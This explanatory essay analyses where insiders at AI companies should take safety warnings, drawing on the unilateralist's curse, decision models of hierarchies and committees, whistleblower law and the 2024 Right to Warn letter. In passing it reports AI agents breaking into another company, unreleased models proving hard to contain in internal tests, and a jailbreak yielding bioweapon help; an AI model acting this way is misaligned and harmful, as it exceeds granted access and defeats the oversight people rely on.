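# Routing AI safety disclosures to regulators and boards instead of the press

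## Why it matters who receives a warning

Whistleblowers report wrongdoing or danger inside the organisation they work for. At companies that develop AI, the danger may lie in a model that nobody outside has seen, and only the few people who tested it may know about it. Whom a whistleblower tells first determines who can check the warning, who can act on it, and what harm the warning itself might do.

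LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide for lawmakers, describes a safety researcher who tests a model before release. She finds that after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets a model past its safeguards), it gives very effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company decides to release it anyway. She could call a reporter, write to a regulator, or bypass her manager and go to the board of directors.

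An employee whose test suggests that an AI model could help someone build a weapon might take her warning to a reporter. The story would put immediate pressure on the company, but it couldn't be taken back, and it would reach rival companies and people who want to build the weapon as well as customers and legislators. LawAI warns that a law protecting every public disclosure about dangerous capabilities might help bad actors or foreign powers reproduce them. If she has misread her test, the correction will come only after the story has done damage. A regulator or board can ask for the test records, have a second team repeat the work, hear from a colleague who disagrees with her, and tell her if she is wrong before anyone outside knows. But they can also ignore her warning without anyone outside knowing, which may do great harm if she is right.

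The researcher is an insider, meaning a current or former employee or contractor who holds non-public information about a company. The recipient is the person or body she tells first. A reviewer is a recipient who judges the warning in confidence, before anything becomes public. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* sorts recipients into three levels. The first is the employer, reached through internal channels up to and including the board. The second is a government body, such as the industry's regulator. The third is the public, usually reached through the press, though the network also counts disclosures to other outsiders at this level.

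People were taking safety warnings to the press in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said that unreleased models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some wanted to stop training new models. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. A reporter with that many sources has compared some accounts, so the report did not rest on one person's hunch. But the published claims are general, and a reader cannot tell which tests they are based on or how many colleagues interpreted the same results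 differently.

A dispute at OpenAI a few weeks earlier concerned a recipient that fits none of the three levels well. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the researchers had allegedly passed material to an outside AI safety organisation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company's stated reason for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and OpenAI had brought it in to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. An evaluator like METR knows the subject and can keep information confidential, but it is neither the employer nor the state.

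The three researchers then addressed a letter to OpenAI's board members and three of its safety and advisory bodies, and published it, so the internal recipients and the public received it at the same time. OpenAI said in a statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what their letter described, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It gave no details, and an outsider cannot tell from the two accounts who is right.

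### The unilateralist's curse

Much of the case for a reviewer rests on a philosophical argument. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members want only what is best for all, and any of whom could take some step alone. One of their examples is a sports team planning a surprise birthday party for its coach. Nearly all the players think the surprise is the point of the party, but one decides it would be more fun to tell the coach in advance and does so, spoiling the surprise for everybody.

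The player who talked was the one most optimistic about talking, and his view alone decided the outcome. A bigger team is more likely to include such a player, even if each player's judgment is as good as before. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning people can do something alone, it tends to happen too often. In their model, when the harm is about as large as the typical error in people's estimates, someone in a group of four will act about half the time. They compare this to an auction, where the winner tends to be the bidder who has most overestimated the item's value.

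Suppose twenty researchers have seen the result of the bioweapon test. Nineteen think publishing it would do more harm than good, and the twentieth calls the reporter. She may be honest and careful and still have the least accurate estimate of the twenty. If so, her disclosure is a false alarm, a term that covers both mistaken warnings and true ones whose disclosure does more harm than good. But she may be right. Then her disclosure is a sound warning, meaning it does more good than harm, and it is lucky that twenty people could have given it, since the other nineteen would have kept quiet. The curse is a problem only when the act is harmful, and nobody in the group knows for certain whether this one is.

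Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. The simplest is for people to share and discuss their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This often fails because people may not know who else is in the same position, may still disagree after seeing all the facts, or may be disagreeing about whether to share the information at all.

Another approach is for each person to allow for the likelihood that others see the matter differently. Someone inclined to act should suppose that she is the most enthusiastic of all those who could act, and ask how good the act would look if that were true. In the worked example, when two people can act, each should hold back unless the apparent benefit exceeds about half the typical error in estimating it. With four people, the threshold rises to a full typical error. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do this calculation, because they rarely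 have values in a form that they can add and compare.

The remaining remedy is a group rule about who decides, which doesn't require anyone to change their opinion. A majority vote would work, as would deference to existing laws and institutions or a joint halt like the one in 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety at the Asilomar conference the next year. Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would lift the curse, because only one person's error would then count.

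Choosing a reviewer is a rule of this last kind, because the insiders leave the decision about publicity to one body, which they can choose on more relevant grounds than height. It also removes an obstacle to deliberation, since twenty researchers can show their evidence to a reviewer without making it public. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the argument, recommends building institutions that make unilateral situations rarer, and a confidential reviewer seems to be such an institution.

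The weaknesses of the tallest-decides rule carry over too. The rule gives no protection if the person who decides is biased or mistaken, and Bostrom and colleagues admit that deferring to institutions can mean deferring to biased ones. A reviewer who reads a single report only replaces the reporter's judgment with their own. Pooling several people's reports or judgments before deciding is closer to the majority vote, which comes near the best attainable result in Bostrom and colleagues' model.

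The unilateralist's curse also has a reverse form, in which good steps happen too rarely because any one member of a group can block them. Bostrom and colleagues cite the permanent members of the UN Security Council, each of whom can veto a resolution. A warning that must get past a manager, then the legal department, then a board committee has the same problem, since any of them can stop it. The likely result is a missed warning, meaning a sound one that leads to no disclosure and no action.

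The strength of this argument depends on whether people already act alone too often or too seldom. Bostrom and colleagues concede that, tested against history, it is "not at all clear" that conformity would have done more good than harm. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. If the officials with access had voted, they would presumably have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the rest, that the imagined vote could include outsiders, and that other pressures to conform may have been so strong in the past that the unilateralist's curse only brought unilateral action back towards the right level.

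An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, reverses that last point. It argues that loyalty to friends and the threat of lawsuits, prison and lost promotions already hold people back too much, and that another norm of deference would make this worse. A commenter on the reply raises what may be a more damaging objection. The model assumes that everyone is pursuing the common good, but most of the people who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers had a part in what the papers revealed. Similarly, at an AI company, the nineteen silent colleagues may have built the AI system and may own shares in the company. If so, their silence is rather weak evidence that speaking would do harm. This is a reason not to let colleagues decide, but a much weaker objection to using a reviewer with no stake in the company.

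In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that staff should object loudly, and sometimes quit and speak in public, because events may move too fast for governments and because companies fear losing the people they need. That is a reason to keep the press available, though it does little to help when the objector is wrong.

### What the law protects

An insider's choice of recipient affects how much legal protection she has. Whistleblower law forbids employers to fire or otherwise retaliate against people who report certain matters to certain recipients. A report that meets both conditions is called a protected disclosure. Someone punished for making one can typically sue or complain to an agency, and may win compensation or get the job back. The United States has no general whistleblower statute for private employees. Congress has legislated industry by industry,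 and technology workers have no dedicated law, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a fact sheet from the House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds.

Federal whistleblower laws usually leave the press off the list of protected recipients. The federal anti-money-laundering law, for example, protects reports to the Treasury Secretary, the Attorney General, a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, or someone with authority inside the company. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) contains exceptions, including two laws on asbestos in schools. One protects telling any other person, and the other protects bringing the problem to the public's attention.

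The condition on what a report is about is the harder one for an AI insider to meet. California's general statute, which LawAI considers the most important one for staff at the leading AI companies, protects people who report a violation of a law or regulation to the government or within the company. It would not protect the researcher with the bioweapon result unless the release broke a law or regulation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the same gap behind the Right to Warn letter of June 2024, whose signatories feared risks that were not yet illegal. Some laws are broader. Illinois protects good-faith reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and California has since passed SB 53, which includes whistleblower rules specifically for AI companies.

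Trade-secret law, like the lists of recipients, favors disclosure to regulators over disclosure to the press. Since 2016, a federal act has given people immunity for revealing a trade secret only if they do so in confidence, to an official or a lawyer, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An insider with technical evidence therefore takes much less risk by going to a regulator than by going to a newspaper, if she can point to a law the company may have broken.

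### Five questions for any recipient

Five questions help determine whether a given recipient is a good one, which neither the philosophy nor the law settles. They apply to a newspaper as much as to a board or an agency.

1. Can it judge the matter? Someone has to understand the test and be able to see the records behind it. LawAI would prefer an agency that already has experience in handling AI security information safely.

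2. Is it independent of the accused? When Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* appeared, OpenAI's whistleblower channels ran through its legal team, the same people who would have to answer a complaint on the company's behalf.

3. Does it see other people's reports? A reviewer with ten reports can notice that they agree, or that nine contradict the tenth. Agreement counts for more if the ten insiders reached their views separately.

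4. Can it compel action? A board can stop a release. An outside evaluator can only advise against one. Officials have whatever powers the legislature gives them: Wiblin describes a draft federal bill, which he says Anthropic circulated, under which the government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single federal court, and the order would lapse after 45 days.

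5. What happens, and by when, if it does nothing? An insider needs to know whether there is a fallback, a second route such as Congress or the press, and how long she must wait before taking it. The deadlines in whistleblower statutes are often about something else. Under the anti-money-laundering law an employee can go to court if the Labor Secretary has not ruled within 180 days, but what she is waiting for is a ruling on her own complaint of retaliation. A model could be on sale for months by then.

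## What a reviewer does to false alarms and missed warnings

A reviewer who can refuse a warning will stop some false alarms, but also some sound warnings. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the reviewer makes each kind of mistake and how much harm each mistake does. Economists studied the same trade-off in the 1980s in how organisations choose which projects to fund.

People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) examine how the arrangement of decision-makers affects an organisation's mistakes. They compare two extremes, a polyarchy, in which any one person can approve a project, and a hierarchy, in which every level must approve it.

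The discussion-paper version, Sah and Stiglitz (1985), works through a case with two people. If each approves a project with probability p, the hierarchy approves it with probability p². The polyarchy approves it with probability p(2 − p), because the second person reviews whatever the first rejects. The difference, 2p(1 − p), is the chance that the two people disagree, since both arrangements give the same result when they agree. The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones. If good and bad projects are equally common and the stakes are equal, the polyarchy does better whenever each person is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one.

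At an AI company, the "project" is the disclosure of a warning. The staff form a polyarchy if any insider can call a reporter, and a hierarchy if a warning has to get past a manager, the legal department and a board committee. Rejecting a good project is a missed warning, and accepting a bad one is a false alarm. The dispute about whether people act alone too often or too seldom, which the Pentagon Papers didn't settle, is then about how often each error occurs. Any insider should be able to speak if insiders are mostly too timid, but more of them should have to agree if they are mostly too rash.

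Most real arrangements lie between these extremes. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) also consider committees, which accept a project once a minimum number of members approve it. Raising that number lets through fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones. The best number is higher when more of the projects are bad, or when a bad one does more damage.

### Ten insiders

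Suppose ten insiders know of the same possible danger, and each decides independently whether to disclose it. Each would disclose it with probability 0.30 if the warning is sound and 0.05 if it is a false alarm. All figures in this example are illustrative, and these two describe people with fairly good judgment who are reluctant to speak.

| Arrangement | Sound warnings that get through | Unsound warnings that get through |
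|---|---|---|
| Any insider can publish | 97% | 40% |
| One reviewer | 78% | 8% |
| Three reviewers in a row | 50% | 0.3% |
| Two independent reports | 85% | 9% |
| One reviewer, with a fallback | 87% | 11% |

If any of the ten insiders can publish, a sound warning stays secret only when all ten keep quiet, so 1 − 0.70¹⁰ = 97% of sound warnings get out. Each insider would publish an unsound warning only one time in twenty, but 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% of unsound warnings also get out, an effect known as the unilateralist's curse.

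Suppose insiders instead take their warnings to a reviewer, who publishes or acts on 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. The reviewer cuts false alarms from 40% to 8%, and sound warnings from 97% to 78%. If a warning must get past three such reviewers, who judge independently, almost all false alarms disappear, but so do about half of the sound warnings.

Another option is to wait until two insiders have independently reported the same danger before acting. The chance that at least two of the ten will report a sound warning is 1 − 0.70¹⁰ − 10 × 0.30 × 0.70⁹, or 85%. The same calculation gives 9% for an unsound one. Requiring two reports therefore saves about a third of the sound warnings that the single reviewer loses, with nearly the same rate of false alarms. Only the insiders have to judge the danger, but someone has to hold the first report until a second arrives, as the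 information escrows discussed in a later section do.

Pooling beats the veto here partly because the insiders are better judges than the reviewer. An insider is six times as likely to report a sound warning as an unsound one, while the reviewer is four times as likely to pass a sound warning as an unsound one. A reviewer who passed 95% of the sound warnings they received and 10% of the unsound ones would do better than the two-report rule on both measures. Overall, 92% of sound warnings and 4% of unsound ones would get through.

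A captured reviewer, meaning one that protects the company it is supposed to judge, would do far worse. If it passed only about a tenth of the sound warnings, the insiders would have been better off with no reviewer.

### When a reviewer is worth having

Let π be the chance that the warning is sound, before anyone has reported it. Let M be the cost of a missed warning and F the cost of a false alarm. Compared with open publication, the single reviewer loses a further 19.4% of sound warnings and prevents false alarms in 32.1% of the unsound cases. The reviewer is worth having only if the expected loss is smaller than the expected saving:

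0.194 × π × M < 0.321 × (1 − π) × F

The reviewer is worth having if M, the harm from a missed warning, is less than about 1.65 × (1 − π)/π times F, the harm from a false alarm, where π is the probability that a warning is sound. At even odds, a missed warning must do less than 1.65 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only one warning in five is sound, the limit rises to 6.6 times. If the captured reviewer also passes a tenth of the unsound warnings, the factor of 1.65 falls to about 0.4.

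Some missed warnings could be extremely harmful. If missing one is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, insiders should publish directly if at least about one warning in sixty would be sound. A missed warning about a model that helps people make biological weapons might well be that bad. But a report that shows other people how to get the same help from the model might be just as bad. The harm from a false alarm may therefore be enormous too, and nobody can say in general which harm is larger.

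Treating every false alarm as equally harmful is also a little unfair to the reviewer, because a regulator that wrongly asks a company in private to delay a release probably does less damage than a wrong newspaper story. But even if the reviewer's own false alarms did no harm, the factor would rise only from 1.65 to about 2.1, because the reviewer already prevents most false alarms.

The two-report rule has a factor of about 2.6, so it is better than open publication over a wider range of costs. But two is the right number only for a group of roughly this size. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, gives a formula for the best rule, which is the smallest number of approvals at which a project's expected profit becomes positive. With ten insiders, even odds and equal costs, the formula gives two reports. With fifty insiders, the best number is eight, and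 a two-report rule would let 72% of unsound warnings through. A body that used the same threshold for a small startup and a large laboratory would therefore have the wrong threshold for at least one of them.

With eight reports from fifty insiders, 99% of sound warnings would get through and only 0.3% of unsound ones. These rates seem unrealistically good. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a large enough committee can get arbitrarily close to perfect decisions, though they emphasise that evaluation costs make this impractical. Such accuracy also requires members to make their mistakes independently, and colleagues at one company probably don't.

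### A second route after a refusal

A fallback recovers some of the sound warnings that the reviewer refuses. If insiders go on to publish half of the refused sound warnings and a tenth of the refused unsound ones, 87% of sound warnings and 11% of unsound ones eventually get through. The factor in the break-even rises from 1.65 to about 3, so the fallback makes a reviewer worth having in many more cases.

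This depends on insiders publishing sound warnings much more often than unsound ones after a refusal, so the reviewer should give reasons. If the reviewer explains that a second team couldn't repeat the test, or that the model's dangerous answer contained an error that would make it useless, a mistaken insider can see where she went wrong and drop the matter. An insider who is right can see that the reviewer has misread or ignored her evidence. A refusal without reasons helps neither of them, and if half of the insiders in each group then published anyway, sound warnings would still reach 87%, but false alarms would rise to 24%.

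The fallback also limits how many sound warnings a captured reviewer can block. If insiders publish half of the sound warnings the reviewer refuses, 53% of all sound warnings get through instead of 10%.

### Corrections that people already make

The 40% figure for open publication applies to insiders who act on their own judgment without considering what their colleagues' silence implies. A more strategic insider would reason that her decision matters only if the other nine say nothing, since otherwise the story comes out anyway. In the example, silence from all nine is nearly sixteen times as likely if the warning is unsound as if it is sound, while her own conviction is only six times as likely if it is sound. Starting from even odds, she should conclude that the warning is probably unsound and keep quiet.

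But if all ten insiders reason this way, all ten keep quiet whatever they believe. Their silence then carries no information, so she should trust her own judgment. To avoid this circle, each insider who believes the warning can disclose it with some probability less than one. If the warning is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and a false alarm is as bad as a missed warning, that probability is about 70%. Insiders then disclose 90% of sound warnings and 30% of unsound ones. Purely rational insiders would therefore be less subject to the curse than in the simple model, but they would still raise more than three times as many false alarms as under the two-report rule.

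They would also need to know how many colleagues have seen the evidence and how willing they are to speak. Bostrom and his coauthors already doubted that people could make a simpler correction. Someone who receives all the reports can just count them.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often deal with the problem even when individuals don't. He imagines a researcher whose computer search for malaria drugs finds a promising molecule, but the program also flags it for possible side effects. Many others are searching too, so the curse applies. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly send the molecule on anyway, because later stages of drug development exist to find side effects. Similarly, an insider's mistake in a confidential report is tolerable if someone competent will check the report next.

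Armstrong would worry about the curse mainly where such protections are missing, as with small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. In 2016 he thought that future AI, though not the AI of the time, would fall into all three categories. This supports creating a reviewer, but the choice of reviewer matters. He writes that when critics attacked experiments that might have made flu viruses more dangerous, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with priorities close to their own. Those methods were designed for ordinary research problems. A board used to judging commercial risks might be no better prepared for a warning about a catastrophe.

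He also applies the curse to technology companies. A large company can release a product to many people at once, and regulators may find a popular product hard to withdraw, so he advises such companies not to rely on their own first judgment of a product's harms and benefits. On this view, a company that releases a dangerous model is acting unilaterally, and an insider's warning may be what stops it. A reviewer who is slow to act on warnings protects the public from rash insiders but leaves it exposed to dangerous releases by companies.

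### When the assumptions fail

The insiders in the example make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that they work in five pairs, and that the two members of each pair always agree because they ran the same test together. Any pair can then satisfy the two-report rule on its own, so the rule lets through 83% of sound warnings and 23% of unsound ones, the same as open publication would. Two reports from the same pair provide no more evidence than one, so whoever counts the reports needs to find out how each insider reached her view.

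Talking to colleagues can have the same effect. Sah cites research in which people interpreting data together change their interpretations to fit the group, even when they gain nothing by conforming and the group is wrong. So insiders who discuss their evidence before anyone acts may all end up better informed, or they may all adopt one person's mistake. A reviewer can reduce the problem by collecting written reports before the insiders compare notes. The reviewer may also make the same errors as the insiders. An outside team that repeats a flawed test will probably get the same flawed result, so its agreement is only weak evidence that the insiders are right.

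When only one person has the evidence, the two-report rule blocks every warning, however sound. The case for a single reviewer is also weaker, because the unilateralist's curse arises only in groups. One insider would disclose 30% of sound warnings and 5% of unsound ones, and the reviewer would reduce these to 24% and 1%. The factor in the break-even falls from 1.65 to 0.67. So a reviewer does the least good when only one person holds the evidence, which is also when outsiders find it hardest to check.

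Even an honest insider may find such evidence hard to explain. Sah observes that two experts have more trouble communicating about an unfamiliar project than about a routine one, because they lack past cases to compare it with. He conjectures that decision-makers may therefore reject very good unfamiliar projects at a high rate. He cites Black and Scholes's now famous paper on option pricing, which two journals rejected, though one later accepted it. Dangers from new AI models are unfamiliar too. If the reviewer passed only half of the sound warnings, instead of 80%, 49% would get through, and the factor would be about 0.66. Sah also suggests that inventors will stop producing unfamiliar ideas if organisations nearly always reject them. Researchers might likewise stop looking for dangers that no reviewer takes seriously.

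People also change their behaviour when they know someone else will check their work. Sah and Stiglitz find that a decision-maker sets a lower bar in a hierarchy, where someone else checks whatever the first person approves, than in a polyarchy, where approval is final and some of the projects on offer have already been rejected elsewhere. Sah and Stiglitz can therefore no longer be sure that the hierarchy lets fewer bad projects through.

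An insider with a confidential reviewer would probably lower her bar for reporting too. Suppose the chance that each insider reports rises from 0.30 to 0.40 for a sound warning and from 0.05 to 0.10 for an unsound one. The single reviewer then lets through 80% of sound warnings and 13% of unsound ones. The two-report rule lets through 95% and 26%, so its false alarms have nearly tripled. Counting reports works well only while insiders remain careful. A reviewer who examines the evidence does better, although the share of unsound warnings that reach the reviewer also rises, from 40% to 65%, which adds work and lengthens any delay. A somewhat lower bar also has a benefit, since a confidential channel is meant for people who would never call a reporter.

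The analysis so far has assumed that delay does no harm. Sah and Stiglitz note that delay can make a project less valuable, for instance when competitors act first, as in a patent race. If the loss grows with the number of successive evaluations, a hierarchy loses the most, because each level waits for the one below, and a committee loses the least, because its members evaluate the project at the same time. Sah adds that extra time may make a decision more accurate in some ways but less valuable, and that the thing to be decided may change in the meantime. During a review, a company might release the model or use it to build the next one.

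If waiting destroys a quarter of the value of every sound warning that the reviewer passes in the example, the loss equals that from the sound warnings the reviewer refuses, since a quarter of 80% is 20%. The factor then falls by half, to about 0.83. If waiting destroys half of the value, the factor is about 0.55. A reviewer can save time by consulting several experts at once instead of one after another. Better still, the company could hold back the model until the review is over, because much less harm would then build up during the wait.

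A reviewer may also expose the source by acting on a warning. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model an official who relies on a potential whistleblower to decide when to intervene against someone who may be misbehaving. The suspect can threaten to retaliate against the whistleblower if the official intervenes. The more closely the official's actions follow the reports, the more an intervention reveals about who reported what, and the easier it is to make effective threats. An official who responds too readily may therefore receive no reports.

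If only three people at an AI company saw a certain test, and a regulator asks for its records the week after one of them reports, the company has a short list of suspects. The three can foresee this before deciding whether to report. Suppose fear of exposure makes each of the ten insiders in the example half as willing to report a sound warning. The single reviewer would then let through 64% of sound warnings instead of 78%. The two-report rule would let through 46% instead of 85%, because it needs two people to take the risk. A regulator could make its visits less revealing by also inspecting companies about which it has received no report, or by asking for many records when it wants only one. Waiting a while would also help hide the source, though delay has its own drawbacks.

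Severe penalties can make it even harder to learn from several reports. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, consider someone who might abuse several people. When the punishment is large compared with the benefit of the crime, abusing one victim makes him less willing to abuse another, so a real victim has reason to doubt that there are others. Yet each victim is more willing to report if others do. Reports can then become almost useless as evidence, and abuse can become common. One remedy they propose is lighter punishment. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, reach a similar result when conviction brings severe punishment and a court combines several accusations to decide whether the accused committed at least one offence, without specifying which.

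This is less of a problem when ten people have seen the same dangerous test, because each knows the others have seen it too. It is more of a problem for complaints about how a company treats individual employees, for example by pressing them one at a time to keep quiet. A company could also split up sensitive work so that no two people saw the same evidence, and a reviewer waiting for a second report would never get one.

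## The Right to Warn letter of June 2024

When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI's governance team in April 2024, the company asked him to sign a promise not to criticise it. He refused, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. The news site Vox reported on the agreements in May. Bullock and Arnold (2025) write that they would have barred former staff indefinitely from criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts. OpenAI apologised and said it wouldn't enforce them.

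On June 4, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to the companies developing the most advanced AI. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name. Of these, Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, Ramana Kumar had left DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked at DeepMind. The other six, four current and two former OpenAI employees, signed anonymously, so nobody still at OpenAI signed by name. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

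Not every signatory had a specific warning to give. Nanda said that he had nothing to report about his current or former employer, and that he signed partly to show that the demands applied to every leading company. Hilton was thinking of companies' voluntary promises, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing models for dangerous abilities. If managers gave the testing team too little time, an employee who noticed would have nobody to tell except the company. Both explanations appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, a commentary that collects much of the debate.

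### Four commitments

The signatories asked companies for four commitments. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders explains what information he thinks each one covers.

| Commitment | Information | Who may hear it | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism | Public facts and personal opinions | Anyone | None |
| Anonymous channel | Any confidential information related to the concern | Board, regulators and an independent expert body | None |
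| Open criticism | Confidential information other than trade secrets | The public, as well as the board, regulators or an independent body | Trade secrets stay protected |
| No retaliation for going public | Any confidential information related to the concern | The public | Other processes have failed, or no adequate one exists |

Under the letter's commitment on going public, insiders should first take concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, once an adequate process for doing so exists. If that process fails, they may go public, and the company must not retaliate. Until such a process exists, they remain free to go public straight away. The signatories also accept that nobody should release more confidential information than necessary.

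This order doesn't fit well with the commitment to open criticism. Suppose an employee has the minutes of a meeting where managers decided to skip a safety test. The minutes are confidential but contain no trade secrets. She could tell the public about them at once under Saunders's reading of the open-criticism commitment, but under the commitment on going public she should first take them to the confidential channel, if there is one. Nothing in the letter settles which commitment applies.

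Information that is dangerous in itself is a bigger problem. Saunders defines trade secrets as information about how a system works that would help another organisation copy it and harm the company's competitive position. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen isn't obviously a trade secret by this definition, though publishing it might do more harm than publishing the company's code. The only safeguard against this is the general advice to avoid unnecessary disclosure.

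### Three recipients at once

The signatories write that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" won't change this. OpenAI had such a structure at the time, with a nonprofit in control of its business.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had recently described using an internal channel to raise a security concern. He said he wrote a memo about the company's weak defences against espionage and sent it to the board after a serious security incident, and that the personnel department gave him a formal warning for this. When OpenAI later fired him, he said, someone at the company told him he was being fired rather than warned again because of the memo. OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked information. Mowshowitz stresses that this is only Aschenbrenner's side, though Mowshowitz had seen no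 denial from OpenAI. If the account is right, employees who expect their managers to punish them for writing to the board may never tell it about problems.

Saunders wants each report to reach people inside and outside the company at the same time, so that someone without a conflict of interest can evaluate it. In his example of a good system, a report goes to every board member, to an employee at a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission if relevant, and to a technical expert at a government body with no regulatory power. His example of a bad system is a phone line to a single director, who can tell who is calling and, as the only recipient, can bury anything embarrassing.

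The recipients also make up for one another's weaknesses. A board can stop a release but has a stake in it. A regulator may have the power to act but lack the knowledge to judge the evidence, which is why Saunders adds an expert body. He would like that body to be credible enough to announce, without giving details, that it has received several confidential concerns about an issue and thinks the company is behaving irresponsibly. The public would then learn that there was a problem, but not how to reproduce it. This would be a useful step between keeping quiet and leaking documents, and the letter has no equivalent.

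The earlier example of ten insiders gives a rough idea of what three recipients add. In that example, 97% of sound warnings and 40% of unsound ones reached a single reviewer, who passed 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones, so 78% and 8% got through overall. Suppose three such reviewers receive each report and judge it independently. If any one of them can act alone, a report fails only when all three reject it, so 0.97 × (1 − 0.2³) = 96% of sound warnings get through, along with 0.40 × (1 − 0.8³) = 20% of unsound ones. If they act only when at least two agree, they pass about 90% of the sound reports they receive and 10% of the unsound ones. Overall, 87% of sound warnings and 4% of unsound ones get through, which is better than the single reviewer on both measures. This suggests that the recipients should compare their conclusions, a step the signatories don't discuss. The real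 gain would be smaller, since all three would be reading the same report and might make the same mistake.

Anonymity makes it harder to pool reports, because a recipient with two anonymous reports may not know whether they came from two people or from one person writing twice. The channel would need to let the recipient ask the sender questions without learning her name.

### What the signatories left open

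Saunders admits that the principles are "not fully precise" and expects anyone who adopts them to work out the details, some of which determine who has the final say.

The signatories describe an adequate process only by its anonymity and its recipients, and do not say who would certify it. A company could therefore open a hotline, declare it adequate, and accuse an employee who calls a reporter of breaking the rules, while the employee could declare the same hotline inadequate and ignore it.

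It is even less clear when a process has failed. The easy case is when nobody replies. Saunders imagines an employee called Eve, whose company's policy allows 30 days to tell her how it will address her concern. She hears nothing, so she talks to a reporter and reveals as little confidential information as she can. But suppose that on day 20 all three recipients tell her that they have repeated her test and found no danger. If Eve can decide for herself that the process has failed, the review will have done little more than delay a mistaken warning by 20 days. If the company decides, it will never say that the process has failed. Saunders writes that companies should avoid retaliating against someone who goes public "claiming the process has failed", which seems to leave the decision with Eve. It would be safer to let the independent body decide, or to count a refusal as a failure only if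 the recipients give no reasons that address the evidence.

The 30-day period is also only one signatory's illustration. A month is too long if the company plans to release the model next week, and it may be too short for an outside team to repeat a difficult test. The letter contains no deadline and no faster route for emergencies.

The signatories also did not name the independent organisation or say who would pay for it. In September 2024, Saunders asked a Senate subcommittee for a clear point of contact for insiders and legal protection for those who use it (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*). He also supported an independent oversight organisation that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed. It would be a public body created by law, which a company could not choose or defund.

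The letter also sets no minimum level of danger. Saunders counts any argument that a system is causing harm, or could in future, as a risk-related concern, and the risks in the letter range from greater inequality to human extinction. So an employee worried about a slightly biased product would have the same right to reveal confidential information after a failed process as the researcher with the bioweapon result. Illinois's test of a "substantial and specific danger" is much narrower.

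### Replies and objections

OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and said it would keep talking to governments and civil society. It also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Both channels were internal, so they didn't meet the letter's request for a way to reach regulators and an independent body, and OpenAI's statement included no promise about employees who go public. A Google spokesman declined to comment to the New York Times, and DeepMind didn't answer TIME. Companies have since set up or published more channels, and AIWI credits the affair with influencing several bills, including California's SB 53.

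Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee who supported whistleblower protection in principle, made the fullest objection. He wrote that leaks of confidential information from leading AI companies could be "outright dangerous", and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary. He thought a narrower right to discuss risks without disclosing confidential material would have been enough.

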